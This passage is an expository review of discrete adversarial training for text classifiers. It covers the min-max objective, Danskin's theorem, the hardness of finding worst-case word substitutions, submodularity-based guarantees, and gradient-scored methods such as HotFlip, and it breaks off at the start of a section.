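# The search for discrete adversarial text examples during training

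## Adversarial training and what changes when the input is text

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. In adversarial training, a program first searches for an altered version of each example on which the model does badly, then adjusts the parameters using that version. Researchers developed the method on images, where the program can change pixel values by tiny amounts in the direction that increases the model's error. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so adversarial training for text needs a different kind of search.

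A film-review classifier receives a review $x$ and outputs one probability for the label "positive" and one for "negative". *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) uses the review "Such an amazing movie!", whose correct label $y$ is positive. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on this example, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. If the same model gives "positive" only 0.4 on "Such an extraordinary film", the loss is about 0.92 and the output flips to "negative", although the review is still positive. The altered review is then an adversarial example, which is a permitted alteration that keeps the correct label but changes the model's output. The perturbation set $S(x)$ is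 the set of all permitted alterations of $x$, including $x$ itself.

### The objective, and how it works on images

For $N$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, adversarial training aims at

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max objective standard for neural networks and traced its form to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding, for one example and the current parameters, the permitted input with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of choosing parameters that reduce that loss. The order matters because the attacker chooses after seeing the parameters. If the trainer still brings the whole objective close to zero, no permitted change to the training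 examples fools the model, whatever search method an attacker uses.

An image classifier's loss has many separate peaks as a function of the pixels, so one would expect the inner maximum to be out of reach for images too. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient ascent (usually abbreviated PGD, since they describe it as descent on the negative loss). Their $S(x)$ holds every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The procedure starts from a random image in this set and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. It then moves every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, puts any pixel that has left its permitted range back at the edge (the projection $\Pi$), and repeats:

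$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big).$$

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 gradient steps of size 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. An ordinary network classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single large gradient step altered the images to fool it. The adversarially trained network still classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Results were weaker on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where an adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

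Two other findings from the same experiments bear on text. Restarting gradient ascent from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per dataset led to peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. This is evidence, though not proof, that gradient ascent comes close to the true maximum on images. The wider CIFAR10 network, when trained against the one-step attack alone, was 95.1% accurate against one-step attacks and 0.0% accurate against attacks of seven small steps. A weak inner search can therefore produce a model that withstands only that search.

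### No small steps between words

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an index number, but token 4,812 is not a slightly altered version of token 4,811. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of real numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. One can take a step along this gradient, but the step usually ends at a vector that is not the embedding of any token. For example, if "amazing" had the embedding (1, 0) and "extraordinary" had (0, 1), a step from "amazing" might end at (0.9, 0.1), which no typed review can produce.

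If each gradient step is projected to the nearest real token, a small step normally returns to the token it started from, so the search makes no progress. A step can be long enough to reach another token, but the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point and may have little to do with the loss at the new token. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, concluded that training strategies from computer vision "rely on gradient information" and so do not carry over to discrete changes. That is a little too strong, since a gradient can still suggest which replacement to try, even though following it no longer keeps the search within permitted inputs. Some methods train on the vectors between real tokens anyway. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, mention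 a common explanation for these methods' limited success, which is that such vectors do not represent real attacks on text.

### Which texts to permit

An attacker on text should search only among token sequences for which the original label is still correct. Among all sequences, those with the highest loss under the label "positive" include "Such a dreadful movie!", and a good classifier should have a high loss on that review under that label. If a trainer maximised the loss over every sequence, the outer step would teach the model that "dreadful" is praise.

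Changing an image can also destroy its label, but the problem is milder than for text. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$ because an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, which makes it impossible for any classifier to recover the label. A small $\varepsilon$ avoids this problem for images because people do not notice the change. Ivgi and Berant point out that every change to a text is perceptible, so the designer of $S(x)$ has to argue on other grounds that the label is preserved, usually that the new words mean about the same as the old.

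Jia and colleagues give every position $i$ in the text its own candidate list $S(x, i)$, which contains the original word and a few similar ones. The perturbation set contains every text formed by taking one word from each list. To build the lists, they start with at most eight neighbours per word, measured in a word-vector space that keeps antonyms far apart, and exclude replacements that make the text much less probable under a language model. They object to an earlier attack that recomputed the neighbours after each replacement, because one change could then allow or rule out others, making it unclear exactly what the attacker was permitted to do.

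Ivgi and Berant use a synonym dictionary and filter its suggestions by context ("similar" is a synonym of "like", but not where "like" is a verb). They describe a common cap on replacements of 10% or 20% of the words in the text, rounded up. Either cap allows only one replacement in a four-word review, so "Such an extraordinary film", which replaces more than one word, would not be allowed.

Such filters can let through replacements that change the meaning. Ivgi and Berant examined the replacements made by TextFooler, a widely used synonym attack, and found some that reversed the sense of a review, such as "unconvincing" in place of "compelling". Training on such an example with the original label teaches the model an error, and counting it as a successful attack makes the model look less robust than it is. A stricter filter also removes legitimate rewordings, so the model learns nothing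 from them. Every robustness figure for text depends on the choice of $S(x)$, so figures for different sets are not directly comparable.

### Danskin's theorem

Suppose that the inner search has succeeded and returned the worst permitted text. The outer step needs the gradient of the maximum with respect to $\theta$, and the worst text itself changes as $\theta$ changes, so it is not obvious that one may treat it as fixed. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, settles the matter. Write $\phi(\theta) = \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$. If a single input $x^{*}$ attains the maximum, then

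$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_{\theta} L(\theta, x^{*}, y).$$

The trainer can put $x^{*}$ into the batch like any other example and compute the ordinary gradient.

The theorem requires that $S(x)$ be compact and that the gradient of the loss in $\theta$ exist and vary continuously. Every finite set is compact, so a finite set of token sequences qualifies. The finite case also has a simple explanation. Each permitted text has its own loss as a function of $\theta$, and $\phi$ is the largest of these finitely many losses. If one text's loss is strictly larger than the others at the current $\theta$, it remains the largest for all sufficiently small changes of $\theta$. Within that neighbourhood, $\phi$ equals that text's loss, so the two have the same gradient. This argument does not require a continuous path between texts.

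When several texts tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the maximum loss $\phi$. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers $\phi$, but Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Suppose texts $a$ and $b$ tie, with gradients $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$. A step along $(-1, -2)$, against the gradient at $a$, lowers the loss on $a$ but raises it on $b$, and so raises $\phi$. A step along $(-1, 0)$ lowers both losses. Exact ties between different texts are presumably rare, but near-ties are not, and with a step of ordinary size they have a similar effect. Training lowers the loss on one rewording and another then has the highest loss, so the search has to run again as the parameters change.

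Discrete inputs therefore make the maximiser $x^{*}$ harder to find but no harder to use, because Danskin's theorem does not depend on how $x^{*}$ was found. *On the Application of Danskin's Theorem to Derivative-Free Minimax Optimization* (2018) finds its inner maximisers with evolution strategies, which search using only the function's values, and uses restarts in case a run stops at a local peak.

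The guarantee no longer holds when the search fails to find the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD training, and instead justifies the method by its good results against the kind of perturbation used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) says that an inner solution far from optimal can give a misleading update. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves convergence with approximate maximisers, but for a box of pixel values and with a test for near-optimality suited to such a box.

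We can apply Mądry and colleagues' argument about local maxima to text. Let $S'$ be the set of texts that the search scored. The search returns the text in $S'$ with the highest loss, so the gradient at that text is the right one for training against an attacker limited to $S'$. How much this helps against a better attacker depends on which texts $S'$ leaves out.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and neither

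An inner step can return three different kinds of number, and much confusion about robustness comes from mixing them up. If a search returns a permitted text $\hat{x}$, and a proof supplies a number $U$ that no permitted text can exceed, then

$$L(\theta, \hat{x}, y)\ \le\ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\ \le\ U.$$

The loss on a found example is a lower bound on the maximum, since a text that the search missed may have a higher loss. $U$ is a certified bound. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of Mądry and Kolter's tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, makes this distinction for images. It also considers computing the maximum exactly, but rules this out for training because it is far too slow. Text presents the same problem, since a review usually has far too many permitted versions to enumerate.

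A relaxation replaces the choice among tokens with a continuous problem, such as a search over mixtures of embeddings. The loss this search finds may be above the true maximum, because a mixture can raise the loss more than any real token, or below it, because gradient ascent stopped at a local maximum below the global one. It is a guaranteed upper bound only if one proves that the continuous region covers all of $S(x)$ and that nothing in the region has a higher loss. Rounding the mixture to real tokens, checking that the result belongs to $S(x)$ and running the model on it gives an actual example, whose loss is a lower bound on the true maximum.

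A small upper bound $U$ guarantees that the model is robust on that example, but a large $U$ may only mean that the proof was loose. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on the example, while a failed attack may only mean that the search missed an adversarial alteration. Measuring with attacks therefore overestimates robust accuracy, the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly under every permitted alteration.

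Raina and colleagues show how large the error can be. They took an ordinarily trained classifier of film reviews and divided its raw output scores by a small constant before converting them to probabilities. This does not change which label scores highest, so every adversarial example still fools the classifier, but accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. With nearly all probabilities close to 1, the attack could not detect which replacements were helping, so it failed more often. The effect can also arise unintentionally. When they rescaled each gradient to a standard length during otherwise ordinary training, the model became just as overconfident and scored 47.2%. Correcting the confidence removed most of the apparent gain in both cases.

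### Offline and online training

The min-max objective requires a new inner search at every training step, against the model's current parameters. Searches over text are slow, so for years most researchers used offline augmentation instead. As Ivgi and Berant define it, one trains a model to completion, attacks it once on each training example, adds the resulting texts to the data under their original labels, and trains a new model on the combined data. This reverses the order of moves in the min-max objective, because the attacker chooses the texts before the new model is trained. Texts that were hard for the old model need not be the worst ones for the new model.

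Online adversarial training attacks the current model throughout training. In Ivgi and Berant's version, half of each batch is original examples and half is examples that an attack has just produced. Raina and colleagues say the inner search takes too much computation to perform at each step. Ivgi and Berant did perform it, with a limit of 1,000 runs of the model per example, so the objection is about how much computation the search takes and how thorough it is.

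Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, use a schedule in between. They generate new adversarial examples before each epoch (a full pass through the data) and train on them for that epoch. They chose this partly because attacks on text often need auxiliary networks to check that the meaning has survived, and these take up memory that the model in training also needs. They give the loss on adversarial examples the same weight as the loss on the originals, and stop attacking reviews once they have adversarial examples for about a fifth of the data. If an attack fails to change the model's predicted label, they skip that review and try another. The min-max objective would not skip it, because a change that raises the loss counts towards the maximum even if the predicted label stays the same.

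## Why the exact maximum is out of reach

Offline and online training both rely on a search that scores only some of the permitted texts. Scoring every text in $S(x)$ would give the exact inner maximum, but this is practical for a short sentence and not for a paragraph.

### Counting the permitted texts

If each of $N$ words has $M$ substitutes, the attacker has $M+1$ choices at each position, counting the original word, so there are $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered texts. With three substitutes per word, two words give 15 altered texts, ten words give about a million, and twenty give about a trillion. If the candidate lists differ in length, their lengths are multiplied together, as in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022). An attacker who can write any tokens in a block of free positions has far more choices. With 30 free positions and a vocabulary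 of 32,500 tokens, there are about $10^{135}$ possible blocks.

Ivgi and Berant estimated the number of permitted texts for the datasets SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews), and BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs).

| Dataset | Words per text | Words with synonyms | Synonyms per such word | Ivgi and Berant's estimate | With at most 10% of words replaced |
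|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 27.7 | about 7 |
| BoolQ | 97.7 | 38.7 | 3.6 | $3.64 \times 10^{25}$ | about $10^{14}$ |
| IMDB | 242.4 | 97.3 | 3.6 | $2.27 \times 10^{64}$ | about $10^{37}$ |

Their estimates are close to what the product formula gives for the average text with no cap on replacements (for IMDB, $4.6^{97.3}$ is about $3 \times 10^{64}$). Their experiments cap replacements at 10% of the words, and the last column applies this cap to the same averages. The cap removes most of the texts, but a computer that scored a billion IMDB reviews per second would still need more than $10^{20}$ years to score one capped set.

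For average SST-2 sentences, however, one can compute the exact maximum, and therefore exact robust accuracy. Scoring every permitted version of such a sentence would take a small fraction of the 2,000 model runs per example that Ivgi and Berant allow each attack when they measure robustness. Longer sentences in the dataset may still have too many versions to score, which the average doesn't show.

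### A large set can have an easy maximum

The maximum can be easy to find even in a set this large. Suppose that every replacement changed the loss by a fixed amount, whatever the other words were. The attacker could then test each replacement alone and keep the best one at each position. For an average IMDB review, this would take about 350 runs of the model and would find the exact maximum among $10^{64}$ texts. If at most $m$ replacements were allowed, the attacker would keep the ones at the $m$ positions with the largest gains. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that a linear approximation of the classifier's output around the original text has this additive form, but the text that maximises the approximation may not maximise the real output.

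In a real classifier, the effect of one replacement depends on the others. Ivgi and Berant illustrate this with an example in which the best single replacement lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.6 and the next best lowers it to 0.65. One more replacement can produce two adversarial examples, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.45, but only from the text at 0.65. Greedy search makes the single best change at each step and never goes back, so it moves to the text at 0.6 and misses both.

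### The reduction from subset sum

Lei and colleagues prove that such interactions can make the problem NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts from subset sum, the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

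Take the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 and the target 14. The proof turns them into a text of four words, whose embeddings have 3, 5, 8 and 9 as their first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Each word has one substitute, whose embedding is all zeros, so replacing a word removes its number from the sum. The classifier adds up the embeddings and gives the text the score

$$-(\text{sum} - 14)^2.$$

The attacker wants the highest score. A text with a score of 0 exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to 14, so anyone who could always find the highest-scoring text could also solve subset sum.

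The unaltered text has the sum 25 and the score $-121$. Replacing 3 and 8 leaves $5 + 9 = 14$, which scores 0, and no other choice does. Greedy search misses this choice because it replaces 9 first and cannot put it back. Single replacements give the sums 22, 20, 17 and 16, and replacing 9 gives 16, the closest to the target. The search then replaces 3, reaches 13 with a score of $-1$, and stops because any further replacement would lower the score. The effect of replacing 3 also depends on which other words have been replaced. It adds 57 to the score of the unaltered text, adds 9 once 8 is gone, and subtracts 27 once 5 and 9 are gone.

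The formula in the printed proof has a sign error. It maximizes the squared distance from the target, which would be easy here (replacing every word gives 0). The accompanying text describes finding the best approximation, so the distance needs a minus sign, as above. The score is then concave in the embeddings, whereas the proposition is stated for a convex classifier. Neither problem affects the conclusion that a very simple classifier can make the search hard.

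NP-hardness describes the worst instances, not typical ones. Subset sum is easy when the numbers are small, because one can go through the list and keep a table of all the sums reached so far. Its hard instances need numbers with many digits, which a network running at ordinary precision can't store. But finding the exact maximum can still be hard for a network with only small weights. Suppose each word has one substitute, and the two stand for "true" and "false". Let each hidden unit output 1 if at least one of three chosen words has the value that unit requires of it, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the outputs can reach the number of units only if some choice of words satisfies every unit, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

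Trained classifiers aren't built from puzzles of this kind, and attacks on them often succeed quickly. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) attacked a recurrent network on IMDB reviews of 10 to 100 words. Their search changed the predicted label for 99.93% of the reviews, using an average of 2,220 model runs per review. The hardness result therefore matters little to an attacker who needs only one adversarial example. It matters more to a trainer who wants the text with the highest loss, because a text that changes the label may still have a much lower loss than that.

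### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

Greedy search comes with a guarantee if each replacement helps less the more others the attacker has already made. To state this, Lei and colleagues define a function of positions. For a set $P$ of positions, let $F(P)$ be the highest score of any text that differs from the original only at positions in $P$, where the score is the classifier's output for the label that the attacker wants. Opening another position can never lower $F$, because the attacker may leave the word there unchanged. The function is submodular if, for all sets $P \subseteq Q$ and every position $i$ outside $Q$,

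$$F(P \cup \{i\}) - F(P)\ \ge\ F(Q \cup \{i\}) - F(Q).$$

Greedy search on $F$ opens the position that raises $F$ most, and repeats this until it has opened $m$ positions. At any stage, adding the whole of the best possible set of $m$ positions would close the gap to the best value. Submodularity implies that the separate gains of the set's members add up to at least the gap, so at least one member closes $1/m$ of it or more, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $m$ steps the gap is at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of its original size, which is less than $1/e$, or about 37%. The search therefore obtains at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain.

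Even this guarantee doesn't ensure that the attack succeeds. Suppose the best text gives a wrong label a probability of 0.75 and the original gives it almost none. Greedy search is then guaranteed to reach only about 0.47, which isn't enough to change a two-label classifier's output. $F(P)$ is also hard to compute because it is itself a maximum over all combinations of words at the open positions. Practical greedy attacks avoid this computation by keeping each replacement once it is made, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

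Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two kinds of network. One is a simplified convolutional network, in which each of several filters responds to every short window of words and passes on only its largest response in the text. Diminishing returns are plausible here, because once one replacement has raised a filter's largest response, another has to exceed the new level to have any effect. Their theorem assumes that

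- the network has no dropout or softmax layer;
- the windows don't overlap;
- the final layer gives every filter a weight of zero or more;
- no permitted replacement lowers the response of any filter.

Text classifiers of this kind normally move the window one word at a time and have final weights of both signs.

Even these conditions do not quite guarantee diminishing returns. Suppose there are three filters with a final weight of 1 each, windows of a single word, and a text where all responses are 0. The first word has two substitutes, one that raises filters A and B to 1 and another that raises filter C to 1. The second word has one substitute, which raises A to 1, and the third word has one, which raises B to 1. If the attacker can change only the first word, the maximum is 2. It stays at 2 if the attacker can also change either the second or the third word, but rises to 3 if the attacker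 can change all three, because the first word can then switch to the substitute that raises C. Adding the second word therefore gains nothing before the third is added and 1 afterward, so returns increase. The proof compares texts with fixed replacements and then takes the maximum on both sides. This step fails when the best replacement for a word the attacker could already change is no longer the same. The argument holds with one substitute per word and windows of one word.

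The other network is recurrent: it reads the text word by word and updates a hidden state. The theorem requires this state to be a single number, the weights on the state and the output to be positive, and the activation function to be non-decreasing and concave. The common activation ReLU is convex, and the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid are concave only for positive inputs. In such a network, the best substitute for each word doesn't depend on the other words, so without a cap on replacements the attacker could choose each one separately. Lei and colleagues attacked a recurrent network with 512 hidden units in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

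### A measured counterexample in BERT

Liu and colleagues tested diminishing returns on BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, after training it to classify IMDB reviews. The text is "I love this movie", and the score is the probability of the label "negative". They report four values:

| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| I love this movie | 0.00002432 |
| I get this movie | 0.00002724 |
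| I love this cinema | 0.00002664 |
| I get this cinema | 0.00003141 |

Replacing "love" with "get" raises the score by 0.00000292 in the original sentence and by 0.00000477 after "cinema" has replaced "movie". The second gain is about 1.6 times the first, so the score isn't exactly submodular. All four probabilities are tiny, and the classifier remains almost certain that each sentence is positive. The example doesn't show how much the lack of submodularity would hurt a greedy attack.

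Liu and colleagues also define the set function differently from Lei and colleagues. Their score $g(A)$ depends on the set $A$ of substitutes that the attacker has put into the text, whereas Lei and colleagues' $F$ depends on the positions that the attacker may change. In the subset-sum example, $g$ has diminishing returns but isn't monotone, because replacing 8 after 9 lowers the score from $-4$ to $-36$. For the same text, $F$ is monotone but lacks diminishing returns, because opening the position of 8 gains nothing when only the position of 9 is open, but gains 1 when the positions of 3 and 9 are both open.

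The BERT example may also show that $F$ is not submodular, but that depends on scores that are missing. The full lists for the same sentence in *HydraText* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) are "enjoy" and "get" for "love", and "film" and "cinema" for "movie". $F$ takes the best word from each list, but the paper reports no scores for "enjoy" or "film". If "get" and "cinema" were the only candidates, both definitions would give the same four values, and $F$ would not be submodular either. Neither case contradicts the theorems of Lei and colleagues, because BERT is neither kind of network.

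Other texts show the same failure. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 texts each from AG News (a collection of news items), SST-2 and IMDB, with a different classifier for each dataset, and found that the score was submodular for only one of the 300 texts. The 63% guarantee therefore can't be relied on. But a single violation of any size is enough to fail this test, and greedy search may still work well on a score with many small violations.

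### A guarantee without exact submodularity

Liu and colleagues therefore looked for a guarantee that weakens gradually as the score departs from submodularity. Let $B_i$ be the candidate list for word $i$ without the original word, and let $V$ be the union of all the lists, with the same word in two lists counted as two items. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{A \subseteq V}\ g(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |A \cap B_i| \le 1 \ \text{for every } i.$$

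A constraint that divides items into groups and limits the number chosen from each group is a partition matroid. Under this constraint, plain greedy search on a monotone submodular score is guaranteed to reach only 1/2 of the maximum, not the $1 - 1/e$ that Liu and colleagues quote. Suppose that the first word has one substitute that raises filter A to 1.01 and another that raises filter B to 1, while the second word's only substitute raises A to 1. Greedy search takes the gain of 1.01, after which the second word's substitute adds nothing, but the best pair of substitutes gains 2.

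Their own algorithm is a local search. It starts from the original text and considers every change of a single word, which may put in a substitute, restore an original word or exchange one substitute for another. It makes the change that raises the score most, and stops when no change raises it. Call the result $A$ and the best permitted selection $A^{*}$. If the score is never negative, a simplified form of their theorem is

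$$2\,g(A) + g(V \setminus A)\ \ge\ g(A^{*}) + \xi\lambda.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures the worst departure from submodularity. It is minus the largest amount by which the gain from two substitutes together exceeds the sum of their separate gains. It is 0 for a submodular score and negative otherwise. The factor $\xi$ counts pairs of substitutes, so the guarantee weakens as the lists of substitutes grow.

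With $\lambda = 0$, either $A$ or its complement $V \setminus A$ reaches at least a third of the maximum, and the algorithm returns the better of the two. If the complement breaks the one-word-per-list rule, Liu and colleagues give it a score of 0, and $A$ alone reaches half of the maximum. The earlier guarantee for greedy search on non-monotone submodular scores is at most $1/n$ when $n$ words have substitutes, or about 1% for an average IMDB review.

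A third of a probability is at most 1/3, however, which is below the half needed to guarantee a change of label when there are only two. The zero score for forbidden selections causes a more serious problem. Suppose that one list contains the words $a$, $b$ and $c$. Adding $c$ to the selection $\{a\}$ breaks the rule and lowers the score from $g(\{a\})$ to 0, whereas adding $c$ to $\{a, b\}$, which already breaks the rule, leaves the score at 0. The second change is therefore better than the first, which diminishing returns would not allow. So a score that is positive for every permitted text can't be submodular once a list has three words, yet the proof of the factor 1/2 assumes both submodularity and a list with more than two words. The general inequality still holds, but scoring forbidden selections as zero usually makes $\lambda$ so negative that the inequality guarantees nothing.

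Liu and colleagues also enumerated every permitted version of one SST-2 sentence for BERT. They computed a guaranteed score just under 0.5, presumably leaving out forbidden selections, and their local search came close to the true maximum. This is encouraging for local search on short sentences, but the guarantee did not avoid the exhaustive search, because computing $\lambda$ required scoring the whole set, which is enough to find the maximum. They also report that local search consistently had higher attack success rates than greedy search, which can only add substitutes.

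### Finding, minimising, proving absence and counting

Knowing the exact maximum loss would answer several questions that otherwise need separate methods. With two labels, the predicted label changes when the loss exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so an adversarial example exists if the maximum is above that value, and none exists if it is below. Yang and colleagues treat showing that one exists and proving that none does as different problems, add two more, and give the complexity class of each for unrestricted networks and tasks.

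Finding an adversarial example is in NP, because checking a proposed text takes only one run of the classifier. It is also NP-hard in general, as the subset-sum example shows if the classifier changes its label exactly when the score reaches 0. Finding the adversarial example with the fewest replacements is NP-hard too. An attack that succeeds with five replacements does not rule out that four would have been enough.

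Deciding whether no adversarial example exists is a problem in coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof. Here that proof is a single adversarial text, but if none exists, there may be no short proof of robustness. An exact count of the adversarial examples would also show whether there are any, but counting them is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

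Proving that no adversarial example exists is easier when the number of replacements is fixed. If the attacker may replace at most $r$ of $n$ words and no synonym list has more than $v$ entries, the number of texts grows no faster than $(nv)^r$, which is polynomial in $n$ for a fixed $r$. Yang and colleagues use this to prove robustness by running the classifier on every text. For an average IMDB review, with the synonym counts of Ivgi and Berant, there are about 350 texts with at most one replacement, 61,000 with at most two, 7 million with at most three and 590 million with at most four. Checking every text with at most two replacements is feasible for a single review but takes a lot of computation if repeated at every training step. With at most four, it is impractical in both cases. A cap of 10% of the words doesn't give a polynomial count, because the permitted number of replacements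 grows with the length of the text.

Counting has a cheap substitute in random sampling. Yang and colleagues draw $N$ texts uniformly from the permitted set and record the share that the classifier labels correctly. To estimate the true share within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough that

$$N > \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Estimating the share of adversarial texts in a set to within 5 percentage points, with 99% confidence, takes a random sample of about 1,060 texts, whether the set holds a thousand or $10^{64}$. In one study, attacks changed BERT's label on more than 89% of IMDB reviews by replacing 4.5 words on average. For more than 90% of the reviews, however, over nine in ten random alterations left the label correct. Most reviews therefore have adversarial versions, but these are usually rare among all the versions of a review.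 If they make up only one in a million, a sample of 1,060 will probably miss them, so it can't distinguish that review from one with no adversarial examples.

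## Gradient-scored flips and beam search, 2016 to 2018

Random changes to a text rarely give it a high loss, but the gradient can guide a search towards changes that do. The first adversarial training methods for text used the gradient either to move the embeddings, which produces no readable text, or to choose among real replacements.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, took the gradient step from images and applied it to embeddings. Let $s$ be the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined into one long vector, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. At every training step they compute

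$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

and add the loss at $s + r$ to the ordinary loss. Among all vectors of length at most $\epsilon$, this one raises a linear approximation of the loss the most. A model could make such a step harmless by learning very long embeddings, so they rescale all embeddings to a standard size.

The method reduced the error on unaltered IMDB reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random noise in place of $r$ gave 7.20%, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and hardly changes the loss. A variant called virtual adversarial training looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's output probabilities. It doesn't use the correct label, so it can also learn from unlabelled reviews. It reduced the IMDB error to 5.91%, compared with 6.78% for random noise. But on short review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, the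 variant raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while the version with labels lowered it to 16.8%.

Training also moved the embeddings. Before training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" because the two words occur in similar sentences. Afterwards it was the nineteenth, so a small step in the embedding space no longer changed "good" to "bad".

Miyato and colleagues called their method regularisation, a way to improve a model's results on new, unaltered data. They did not offer it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Later methods that train on embeddings were again proposed as defences.

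*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) tested how well training on perturbed embeddings protects against real replacements. A recurrent network had to tell mouse coding DNA from scrambled sequences, and the attack swapped DNA triplets for others that encode the same amino acid. These swaps leave the protein unchanged, so the label is much more likely to stay correct than after a synonym swap. Accuracy under attack was 8.9% after ordinary training and 33.9% after training on perturbed embeddings, while accuracy on unaltered sequences was almost the same. Training on vectors that no attacker can produce therefore gave some protection, but the network still misclassified most sequences under attack.

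### Scoring every flip with one backward pass

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) searched only among real texts. They mainly attacked a news classifier that reads text character by character. Their basic operation, the flip, replaces one character with another. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" at 57% to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

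HotFlip represents the token at position $i$ by a one-hot vector $x_i$, which has a 1 in the entry for that token and a 0 in the entry for every other token in the vocabulary. Flipping token $a$ to token $b$ subtracts 1 from the entry for $a$ and adds 1 to the entry for $b$. To first order, the loss changes by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} = (e_b - e_a)\cdot g_i,$$

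where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The two sides are equal because the model obtains its embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by the table of embeddings. This number is the first-order score of the flip.

In the earlier example, "amazing" is at (1, 0) and "extraordinary" is at (0, 1). If the gradient at that position is (−0.5, 0.5), "extraordinary" scores $(-1, 1)\cdot(-0.5, 0.5) = 1.0$, while "wonderful", at (0.7, 0.2), scores 0.25. The search uses the gradient only to compare actual words.

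One backward pass gives $g_i$ for every position, and multiplying these gradients by the embedding table gives the score of every flip. A text of 200 characters over an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible flips. Estimating all their losses takes one forward and one backward pass, instead of the 13,800 forward passes needed to measure them exactly.

### Insertions and deletions

HotFlip expresses insertions and deletions as several flips in a row. To turn "past" into "pas!t", it flips "t" to "!" and the empty position after the word to "t". To delete the "o" from "actor", it flips "o" to "r" and the old "r" to an empty position. The score of an insertion or deletion is the sum of the scores of its flips.

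An insertion or deletion near the start of a long word takes many flips, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide its score by the length of the combined change, which is $\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ flips. This ranks operations by estimated rise in loss per unit of distance. A deletion made of two flips with a total score of 1.0 gets 0.5, which ranks it below a single flip with a score of 0.8, which gets 0.57. In their experiments, about 80% of the attack's operations were flips, and deletions were about twice as common as insertions.

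### Why the linearised problem is easy, and where it errs

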